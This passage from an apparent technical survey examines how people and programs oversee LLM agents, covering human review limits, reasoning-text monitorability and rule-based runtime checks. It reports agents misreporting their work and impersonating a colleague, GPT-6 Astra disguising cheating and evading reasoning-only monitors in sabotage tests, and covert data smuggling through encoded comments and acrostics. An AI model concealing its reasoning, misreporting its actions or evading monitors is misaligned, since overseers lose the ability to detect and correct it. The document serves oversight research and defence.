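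For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the checklist, with links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the original display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a figure calculated here from the published averages. Catching a wrong answer took them 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original, though with so few people this difference could be chance. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original.

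The checklist may have caused some of that false confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the refund run, "find the amount for each order" could get a tick in the same way. A tick should depend on a tool result, and the display should link to that result.

### Evidence in the record that no agent used

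*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on the evidence. The agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify an answer noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

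There was usually time to step in. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. No person watched these runs, however, so the study can't show how much of the evidence a person would have noticed.

A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated each trace. It read the whole trace and filled in 38 fields, using a protocol of about four pages and one worked example. The fields covered where the fault began, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did in response. A program checked the format of each record, and every field that named a step had to point to a real place in the trace.

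This makes individual records easy to check, but no person has yet checked a sample to measure how often they agree with the records. Because only one instance annotated each trace, there is also no measure of agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues did compare the starting points of the faults with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59%. That comparison tests where Claude placed the fault. It doesn't test whether Claude was right that other evidence contradicted it, which the 72% depends on.

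The choice of runs also makes the percentages rough. Wang and colleagues completed only 96 of 203 traces, in batches instead of a random sample, and left out seven others that were too long to read in one pass. One of the 96 turned out to have a correct answer. They studied no successful runs for comparison, and those may contain many apparent contradictions too. If so, a display that highlighted every one would constantly distract people. Still, the result suggests that it would be useful to place each claim next to the tool results that support or contradict it, so that nobody has to remember something from forty steps earlier.

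Using a text search rather than Claude's judgement, they found that in 25 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter had stopped the agent and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A display should label who or what produced the final answer.

### The limits of a human watcher

Agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents and about 5 for an adult reader. Reading everything one agent writes would take six to nine times as long as the agent takes to write it. Many developers also run several agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, of whom eight usually had three sessions open and several had returned to one to find the agent stuck on a question.

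Their answer was a dashboard with a card for each task. It updates about every 2.5 seconds, and a card turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs attention. The full system also includes a planning tool and automatic session notes. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six coding tasks, one with the system and one without. With it, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. They didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting an agent. They didn't have to review the code, so the extra speed doesn't show that they caught more faults.

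A person watching only one agent can still miss a lot. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that when people oversaw agents operating graphical interfaces, the common split screen, with the agent's written plan beside its live actions, forced them to divide their attention. They protected themselves from some manipulative web pages, but partly by stopping the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them.

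In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch faults that trigger no warning. They asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told all participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

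Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judges its reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong people.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Learning about their own mistakes may have helped more. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results, though practice could explain some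 of that rise.

People also develop shortcuts for checking an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Developers who rely on this shortcut can miss defects that the tests don't catch.

Approval can become a habit as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so size doesn't explain the rise. Some of the new trust may have been justified, since approval counts don't show how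 many approved changes were faulty. These were also reviews of finished code, which give a person more time than when an agent is waiting for permission to run a command.

### Giving the watcher less to read

An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites Claude Code usage data showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been saving their attention for moments when something looked wrong. That works only if the display shows that something is wrong before the agent takes an irreversible action. It makes sense to let the refund agent read orders freely but require a person's approval for the payment.

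Highlighting can direct attention within a long run. Conklin and North suggest ranking each step *v* by S(v) = U(v) × D(v), where U is how uncertain the step is and D is how much depends on it. In the refund run, the amounts for A and C both affect the payment, so D is high for both. But a tool returned A's amount, 40, and nothing returned C's, 55, so only C's would rank near the top. The formula is untested, and its results would depend on who or what estimates U, possibly a second model. Conklin and North add that a low score must never stop a person from opening a step.

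People may not act on a warning even when it is correct. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alert. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points to older research showing that people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. A monitor that highlights too many steps without faults will probably have the same effect. For the most consequential actions, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a review by a second person.

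Showing only exceptions saves the most reading. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent instead renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A person shown just those two actions would have had a good chance of finding the fault in seconds.

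Deciding what counts as an exception is harder when the fault is an assumption the agent didn't mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't report to its user and locate the evidence for them. One such choice is an assumption the agent made because its instructions were incomplete. If the monitor includes the evidence, a person can check its claim without searching the whole trace.

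For the refund agent, such a display could be a small card shown before the payment. It would list 40 for order A and 25 for order B, each with a link to its tool result, and 55 for order C with the words "no tool result". The shop's operator could spot the problem without reading the sixteen spans. But if the tool had returned an incorrect 55 for order C, all three amounts would have links and the card would not show the error.

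## Deciding how far to trust the reasoning text on the screen

In the refund run, the word "probably" is the only hint in the agent's own words that it guessed the amount for order C. An operator may never see that word, because many model providers don't release the full reasoning text. Even the full text may misstate why the model did something.

### What the reasoning panel contains

A display may show the full reasoning text, a summary written by another model, or neither. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold their hosted models' full reasoning text from customers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), returns the reasoning with the answer.

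| Provider | Reasoning a developer gets by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, newer models | None | A summary, or short progress updates |
| OpenAI, hosted models | None | A summary |
| Google, Gemini models | None | A summary |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The reasoning text, in its own field | |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a model's raw reasoning, and a different model writes the summary of it. A trial setting hides the reasoning but shows progress updates, which are notes the agent writes between tool calls for the person watching. The developer receives a summary of each note, and the agent can choose not to write one. A newer Claude model may refuse if asked to write out its reasoning in its answer.

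OpenAI includes reasoning summaries only if a developer opts in, and some organisations must verify their identity first. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a different convention for its open-weight model, in which the server returns the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a summary can be empty even when a developer requests one, for example because the model reasoned very little. Moonshot AI's *Use thinking models* describes reasoning that streams before the answer, so a display can show it live.

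Outside safety testers can't always read a model's reasoning either. Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception before its release, could read the model's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It couldn't read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with an older model instead.

A summary of step 7 in the refund run might leave out the word "probably". Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't compare them with the original. The display should therefore label the panel "full text", "summary" or "withheld". OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so the display can show, for example, that a two-line summary condenses 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

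### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict or detect what the agent does, which can be true even when the text is unfaithful.

Suppose the documentation for the refund tool contains a sample refund of 55, and the model copies that number. Its reasoning text reads, "Similar orders usually get about 55, so the amount is probably 55." This text is unfaithful, because the model didn't get the number from similar orders. But it still shows that the amount is an estimate, and anyone who reads it before the payment can predict that the agent will pay an amount no tool has returned. If the text had read "The amount for C is 55", a reader could not have learned either of these things from it.

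Monitorability matters more to an operator watching a live run. They need to know at the time that the number is a guess, but can find out later where it came from.

### Testing faithfulness with hints

The best-known test of faithfulness is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

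Both models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The design also limits what the results show about agents, because a model can use a hint to choose option C without writing anything down, while writing out a plan is more useful in a long task with many tool calls.

### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Guan and colleagues published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests that several later studies have adopted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the tests work. An agent performs a task, a judge model answers a question about what the agent did, and the researchers compare its answer with labels from a separate grader. There are three types of test:

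- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the judge model can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as physics questions that require a particular theorem, and ask whether the judge model can identify the steps the agent took.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the judge model to predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

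An intervention test comes close to testing faithfulness because the judge model has to find the real cause of an answer. The other two types of test don't depend on the agent's stated reasons being true.

The score, called g-mean², is recall multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate. The example monitor from earlier, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A monitor that flagged every run would score 0, and one that flagged half the runs at random would score 0.25.

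OpenAI compares judge models that see only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found this again in 2026.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score to study models that reuse the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 attempts with a hint and 40 of 100 without it. The hint must account for at least 40 of the 80 successes, a share of 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30 of the 80 successes to the hint, a share of 0.375, its score is 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75. Scores are capped at 1 and the formula has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every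 success to the hint would score 1. Scores on this scale therefore can't be compared with scores on OpenAI's.

Shorter reasoning text is not necessarily harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma model that generates text by diffusion, refining many words at once instead of writing them in order. The diffusion version wrote less reasoning than ordinary Gemma in every test but was about equally monitorable. However, it never misbehaved in the one outcome-property test available, so the paper has no comparison for that type of test.

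### GPT-6 Astra

The clearest sign that reasoning text is becoming less useful comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A judge model that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. A judge that read everything also did worse at most output lengths, while one that read only the actions did better.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and it often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap closed.

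In two of the tests, though, longer reasoning didn't help. One put a patient's opinion into a health question, and the other concerned destructive actions. In both, the change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so an operator reading it would have seen no sign of what had influenced the model.

In a test with coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its cheating as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit about getting around a restriction. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

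Some of the apparent improvements are misleading too. In one test, both models followed an instruction to smuggle confidential figures into a conference summary. Astra was easier to catch from its actions because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Some results also depend on very few runs, since OpenAI requires only three positive examples to report an outcome-property result.

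### Reasoning written to order

A model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI measures this ability, which it calls controllability, with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question or coding problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%.

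In one example, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air before answering correctly, so an operator reading its reasoning panel would have learned nothing about the answer.

High controllability doesn't always mean low monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models, using six of Guan and colleagues' tests. The relationship depended on the test and on whether the models were told to add something to their reasoning, change its style or leave something out. So a high controllability score is a warning sign, but it can't replace a direct test of monitorability.

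Newer models can also do more without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra was at least 98% accurate on ten sets of questions that it had to answer with a single token. GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four of them. The questions were too easy to show Astra's limit, so the estimate relies on ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, all of which Astra is assumed to fail. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. The refund agent could make its mistake without writing any reasoning, because guessing 55 and adding it to 40 and 25 is easy for a model like this.

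In another test, OpenAI gave Astra a real coding task and a secret instruction to sabotage OpenAI's systems, for example by turning off monitoring, and told it to avoid detection. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors with access to its actions caught far more of the sabotage, and a sensitive one that read the whole run missed almost none.

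This reverses the result from the ordinary tests, where reasoning was more useful than actions. The reversal makes sense because an agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning but still has to carry out the sabotage. An operator who is unsure which situation applies should look at both the reasoning and the actions.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The question about the white horse required only recall, so it isn't a counterexample. Evasion may therefore be a risk mostly in tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, although the number of such tasks is growing.

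### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning. They reasoned that on a hard enough task, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so a harmful plan is likely to appear there. They also warned that this chance to monitor models is fragile, because training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions, and new types of model might reason without words. They asked developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

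The argument concerns tasks that are too hard to do without writing. The hint study found that the text is often unfaithful, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because taking a hint doesn't require writing.

A more serious objection, based on Astra, is that the set of such tasks is shrinking. Astra also casts doubt on whether careful training is enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, yet controllability rose during training. The company doesn't know why and is still investigating.

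Developers also risk relying too much on a method that may not last. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reasoning text will very probably no longer be adequate for what developers now use it for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need other ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning. One candidate is to examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new evidence that its models are aligned, but it doesn't give a figure for that limit.

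OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better in alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. But if Astra is harder to monitor, some of that drop could come from misaligned responses the monitor missed.

The objections are good reasons not to rely on reasoning text alone, but the text is still worth using because it improves detection in ordinary use and takes little effort to read when the provider makes it available.

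### How visible reasoning affects the reader

People can misread even accurate reasoning text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers determined the correct answers by changing the text and measuring the effect on the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning text to learn how it reached its answer may therefore be inventing much of the explanation.

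Explanations can also make people more trusting without making them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The systems were much simpler than today's agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2026, when people accepted an agent's wrong answers because its process looked reasonable.

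It seems sensible for a display to show tool results first and keep the reasoning text one click away, so that the person forms a view of the evidence before reading the agent's account of it. But a passage that signals trouble, such as "probably 55", should be visible immediately.

### A working rule for the refund run

The operator can check a statement about what a tool returned or what the agent did against the trace, which holds the calls and their results. No tool result can confirm a statement about why the agent did something. The table applies this distinction to four sentences that might appear on the operator's screen. The third comes from the unfaithful version of step 7.

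| Sentence | What the trace can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "The amount for A is 40" | The tool returned 40 | Whether the shop's own record is correct |
| "The amount for C is probably 55" | No tool returned an amount for C | Where the 55 came from |
| "Similar orders usually get about 55" | Whether the agent looked up any similar orders | Whether they were the reason it chose 55 |
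| "Three refunds paid, 120 in total" | A payment of 120 went through | Whether 120 was the amount due |

The operator should hold the payment if the reasoning contains a worrying sentence, even if that sentence turns out to be unfaithful, but should never release it on the basis of a reassuring sentence alone. If the text read "I have confirmed the amount for C", the operator should look for a successful call that returned the amount. On finding three timeouts instead, the operator should hold the payment. The same check works when the provider withholds all the reasoning, as long as the trace includes the calls' arguments and results.

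## Checking steps against rules and tool results

When an agent writes "I have confirmed the amount for C", an operator can look for a tool result that supports the claim. A program can apply this fixed rule at every step, without training data or a second model. Such checks usually take milliseconds, so they barely delay the agent when they run in a hook or in the harness.

### Six checks on the refund run

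| Check | What the program compares | Outcome on the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The call's arguments with the fields and types the tool declares | Passes throughout; "Pay 120" is a valid call |
| Repetition | The call with earlier calls | Fires at step 6, the third identical call |
| Order | The call with the events before it | Fires at step 7, because no amount for C has arrived |
| Required call | The calls so far with those the task needs | Fires at step 7, if only successful calls count |
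| Result shape | The result with the forms the tool can return | Passes on 40 and 25; the timeouts return nothing to check |
| Figures | The agent's numbers with the tool results | Fires at step 7, on 55 and 120 |

A schema check catches malformed calls, such as a payment whose amount is a word instead of a number, but it can't catch a valid call with the wrong amount.

For the figure check, the program collects the numbers that tools returned, 40 and 25, and compares them with the numbers in the reasoning text and the payment request. No tool returned 55, and 40 and 25 don't add up to 120. A hook can stop the payment because of the 120 in the request, even without the reasoning text.

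The check has to allow some arithmetic, since no tool would have returned the correct total of 100 either. Dubey's version accepts any figure that is a tool result or an arithmetic combination of tool results, which can be too permissive. The refund run has three orders, and 3 × 40 = 120, so a check that allowed multiplication by the number of orders would let the payment through. When the task is a sum, adding up the refunds and comparing the totals is safer.

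A check also needs to track which result a number came from. If the refund tool's output included a sample refund of 55, a program that searched all the output for "55" would count that as a match. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check of where values came from on recorded attacks. One planted line of text defeated it on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it prevented this. For the refund agent, the check would accept an amount for C only if it came from a successful call for C.

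A name or number that appears in no tool result can still be correct. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) asked agents where to find functions and classes in public code, and checked whether every name, path and number in the answer had appeared in a tool result. With an ordinary prompt, every answer from Qwen3.5-397B failed the check, yet about half were correct, presumably because the model remembered the code from training. An answer with no names, paths or numbers, such as "I couldn't find it", passes automatically.

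### When two calls count as the same

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a repetition detector that is on by default. According to the documentation, the detector can halt a run after three identical actions that end in errors, four identical actions with identical results, or six cycles of two alternating actions. It compares the tool, the content of the action and the agent's thought, and ignores details such as identifiers.

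Including the thought in the comparison would probably let the refund go through, because the agent writes "Get the amount for C" at step 4 and "Try again" at steps 5 and 6, so only two of the three actions match. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, compares only the inputs by default, and those are the same in all three calls.

Some tools are meant to be called repeatedly, such as one that checks whether a long job has finished, so OpenRouter lets developers turn off blocking for a particular tool and only record the repetition. It can also run the next turn on a stronger model. Because successful runs often contain repetition too, a warning or a pause before the next irreversible action makes more sense than ending the run.

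### How an ordering rule becomes a state machine

To check the order of actions, a program has to remember earlier ones. A state machine does this by reading one event at a time and keeping only what the rule needs. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines a monitor as a machine with a set of states Q and a starting state q₀. When the monitor is in state q and reads event σ, it moves to state δ(q, σ). A second function, λ, gives the verdict for the new state.

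Suppose the rule is that the refund agent may pay only after it has received an amount for every listed order. The state is the set of orders that still lack an amount. A successful read removes an order from the set, and a failed read changes nothing. A request to pay moves the machine to a "refused" state unless the set is empty.

| Step | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | No list yet | None |
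| 1 | List of orders arrives | A, B and C missing | Allow |
| 2 | Amount for A arrives | B and C missing | Allow |
| 3 | Amount for B arrives | C missing | Allow |
| 4–6 | Three errors for C | C missing | Allow |
| 7 | Agent requests payment | C missing, payment refused | Block |

The machine counts a read only when it succeeds, but it reacts to a payment as soon as the agent requests it. If it counted requested reads, step 4 would have emptied the set and the payment would have gone through. If it waited for payments to complete, it would react too late to stop them.

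Blocking the payment needn't end the run. If the agent reads order C again and the tool returns 35, the set is then empty and the machine allows the next payment. Ferrando contrasts this with a machine that stays in its violation state and rejects every later request, including correct ones. A permanent violation is useful in an audit record, but a gate in front of a payment tool should usually be able to recover.

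At this point the machine would also allow a payment of 120, because it checks the order of events but not amounts, so it needs to be used together with the figure check. Ferrando tested a similar combination on 34 scripted tool requests, six of them unsafe. A monitor for order and timing let two unsafe requests through, and a monitor for the content of reports let through a different two. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe requests. The requests were chosen for the test, so the results don't show the error rate for real agents.

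Each run also needs its own state. When Ferrando removed the labels that kept two incidents apart, approval for one let the agent send a report about the other. A shop that handled two refunds with one shared machine could make the same mistake.

Researchers often write ordering rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. A program can then turn the formula into a state machine. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the rule that a refund may come only after a policy check:

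(¬refund U policy check) ∨ G ¬refund

In words, either there is no refund until a policy check happens, or there is no refund at all.

A live monitor can't enforce every such formula. If each refund must eventually lead to a confirmation message, the rule stays pending during the run, because the agent may still send the message, and fails only if the run ends without it. To catch the omission earlier, the rule needs a deadline, such as requiring the confirmation to be the agent's next action. Required calls need deadlines too. In the refund run, the agent must read C before making the payment.

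### A rule language for agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language in which each rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

```
rule @hold_unsupported_payment
trigger Pay
check !amount_matches_results
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent calls the payment tool, the program evaluates the condition. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the amount doesn't match the tool results. The agent then has to wait for a person's decision. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider. AgentSpec can also apply rules to the result of an action and at the end of a run.

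Most of the work lies outside the short rule. Someone has to write the function `amount_matches_results`, decide which arithmetic it allows, and decide what happens if the check crashes or takes too long. For the refund agent, it seems sensible to let reads continue in that case but hold payments.

AgentSpec took about 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions for an event. In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. With the rules on, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test collection, so the approach would probably do worse against hazards nobody had described.

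Models can also write the rules, as OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, did for the same robot. Some of its rules were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Others were too narrow and missed hazards such as a kettle of wine on a burner. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But they also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which would make it the recall, so it is unclear whether the rules more often blocked safe actions or missed risky ones.

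Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a system that generates its rules from the tools' schemas and the company's written policy. It then checks a failed run step by step and records each violation with its evidence. A person should still review generated rules before they can block anything.

### What happens when rules can block an agent

Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Each task came with a written procedure that permitted the customer's request in some cases and forbade it in others.

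| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Compiled rules check each call | 90% | 98% |

The rules were almost as permissive with allowed tasks as no supervision, and as strict with forbidden ones as a second model. With a weaker agent, the rules still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while written instructions blocked only 45%. However, the method suits procedures with exact conditions, and the researchers compiled their rules directly from the procedures in the test.

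The response to a violation can both stop the agent and help it. Xiao and colleagues' system tells the agent which rule it broke and, where possible, what to do first. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar design that can also suggest corrected arguments. After step 7, the refund agent could receive the message "Payment held: no amount for order C".

Ending a run after repeated rule violations may be worse than not intervening. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial arithmetic procedures, where the most common weakness was the order of calls. When the harness blocked a forbidden call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it, five of the seven models followed the procedure more closely. The other two, already among the better models, did slightly worse. When the harness ended the run after repeated violations, four of the seven had their worst results because they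 had no chance to correct themselves.

### Dubey's study of fixed checks

Dubey's August 2026 study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents ran in LangGraph, AutoGen and a custom loop. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all of which are now old or small. Dubey injected faults into many of the runs at known steps, and also collected runs in which the agents failed on their own. The paper is inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, giving 770 in one place and all of them in another.

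Three of the checks need no record of normal behaviour. The totals check recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results. The coverage check confirms that the agent made every call the task required. The shape check compares each result with the forms the tool that produced it can return.

The totals check caught 60% of failures, and adding the coverage check increased this to 96%. Neither check raised a false alarm in 63 healthy runs, though that is too few runs to rule out occasional false alarms. Dubey's statistical monitor caught about as many failures as the totals check alone but raised more false alarms.

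Dubey had written these checks after looking at failures in the same data, which biases the result in their favor. A better test applied the unchanged checks to 120 later runs on new tasks. They caught 54% of failures using totals alone and 93% with coverage added, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. On the same tasks with Llama 3.1, they caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 successful runs. That failure rate is far from typical for an agent of late 2026, but the checks didn't need retuning for Llama 3.1.

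The high recall also depends on the kind of task. Each run had a known list of required calls and a total that a program could recompute, and many failures were arithmetic mistakes. An agent's market report has no single total to check.

The separate figure check, which looks for a source for each amount, was less sensitive. In a small test where Dubey provoked the agents into inventing inputs, it caught about half of the 11 cases and raised no false alarms in nine healthy runs. The totals and coverage checks caught all 26 fabrications in the wider set of provoked failures, so recomputing the result is worthwhile as well as tracing individual numbers.

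The shape check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with injected corruption in the tool results. In 215 of 218 flagged runs, the alarm came within one step of the fault. The check also caught 44% of injected loops but none of the other injected faults. It would fire if the refund tool returned half a table with its closing marks missing, but it would catch a correctly formatted table with half the rows missing only if the program knew how many rows to expect.

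### Repairing a flagged run

Dubey also tested whether an alarm could lead to a repair. The program took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there. All the approaches below started from that step, so they differ only in what the agent received after the rollback.

| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it simply tried again | 16% |
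| The name of the failed check, without any values | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% |
| The finding and an instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An adaptive strategy | 21% |

Going back explains only the first 16 points of the 45%, and naming the failed check explains the rest. Of the five approaches Dubey tested, only naming the failed check still beat simply trying again after correction for multiple comparisons. Surprisingly, giving the agent the values didn't help more, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total.

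Across all 120 runs in that set, the best approach raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any of them. It needed 6.4 model calls for each recovered run, compared with 14.7 for blind retrying.

For the refund agent, the program would hold the payment at step 7 and send the agent back to step 6 with a message that the total had failed its check. If the refund tool had recovered, the agent could get 35 and pay 100. If the tool was still down, it would time out again. In Dubey's tests, retries didn't fix broken tools, and the useful response was to end the run early or pass it to a person.

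### What fixed checks can't cover

Rule-based checks may miss unsafe runs mainly because nobody wrote the rules that would catch them. When Xiao and colleagues ran their rules over recorded customer-service runs from 23 models, false alarms stayed below 1% for 19 of the models, but the rules missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs. Almost all the misses came from missing rules, so reading the trace more accurately wouldn't have helped much. Correcting the most influential input to the rules raised recall only from 75.1% to 75.4%.

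Some rules can only be written after the run begins. In the medical scheduling case, the patient asked the agent to keep the old appointment until a new one was confirmed. A state machine could easily enforce that sequence, but only if something first turned the request into a rule. Tool results can also change what the agent should do. If a tool result showed that order C was cancelled, a rule that required its refund amount would block a correct payment.

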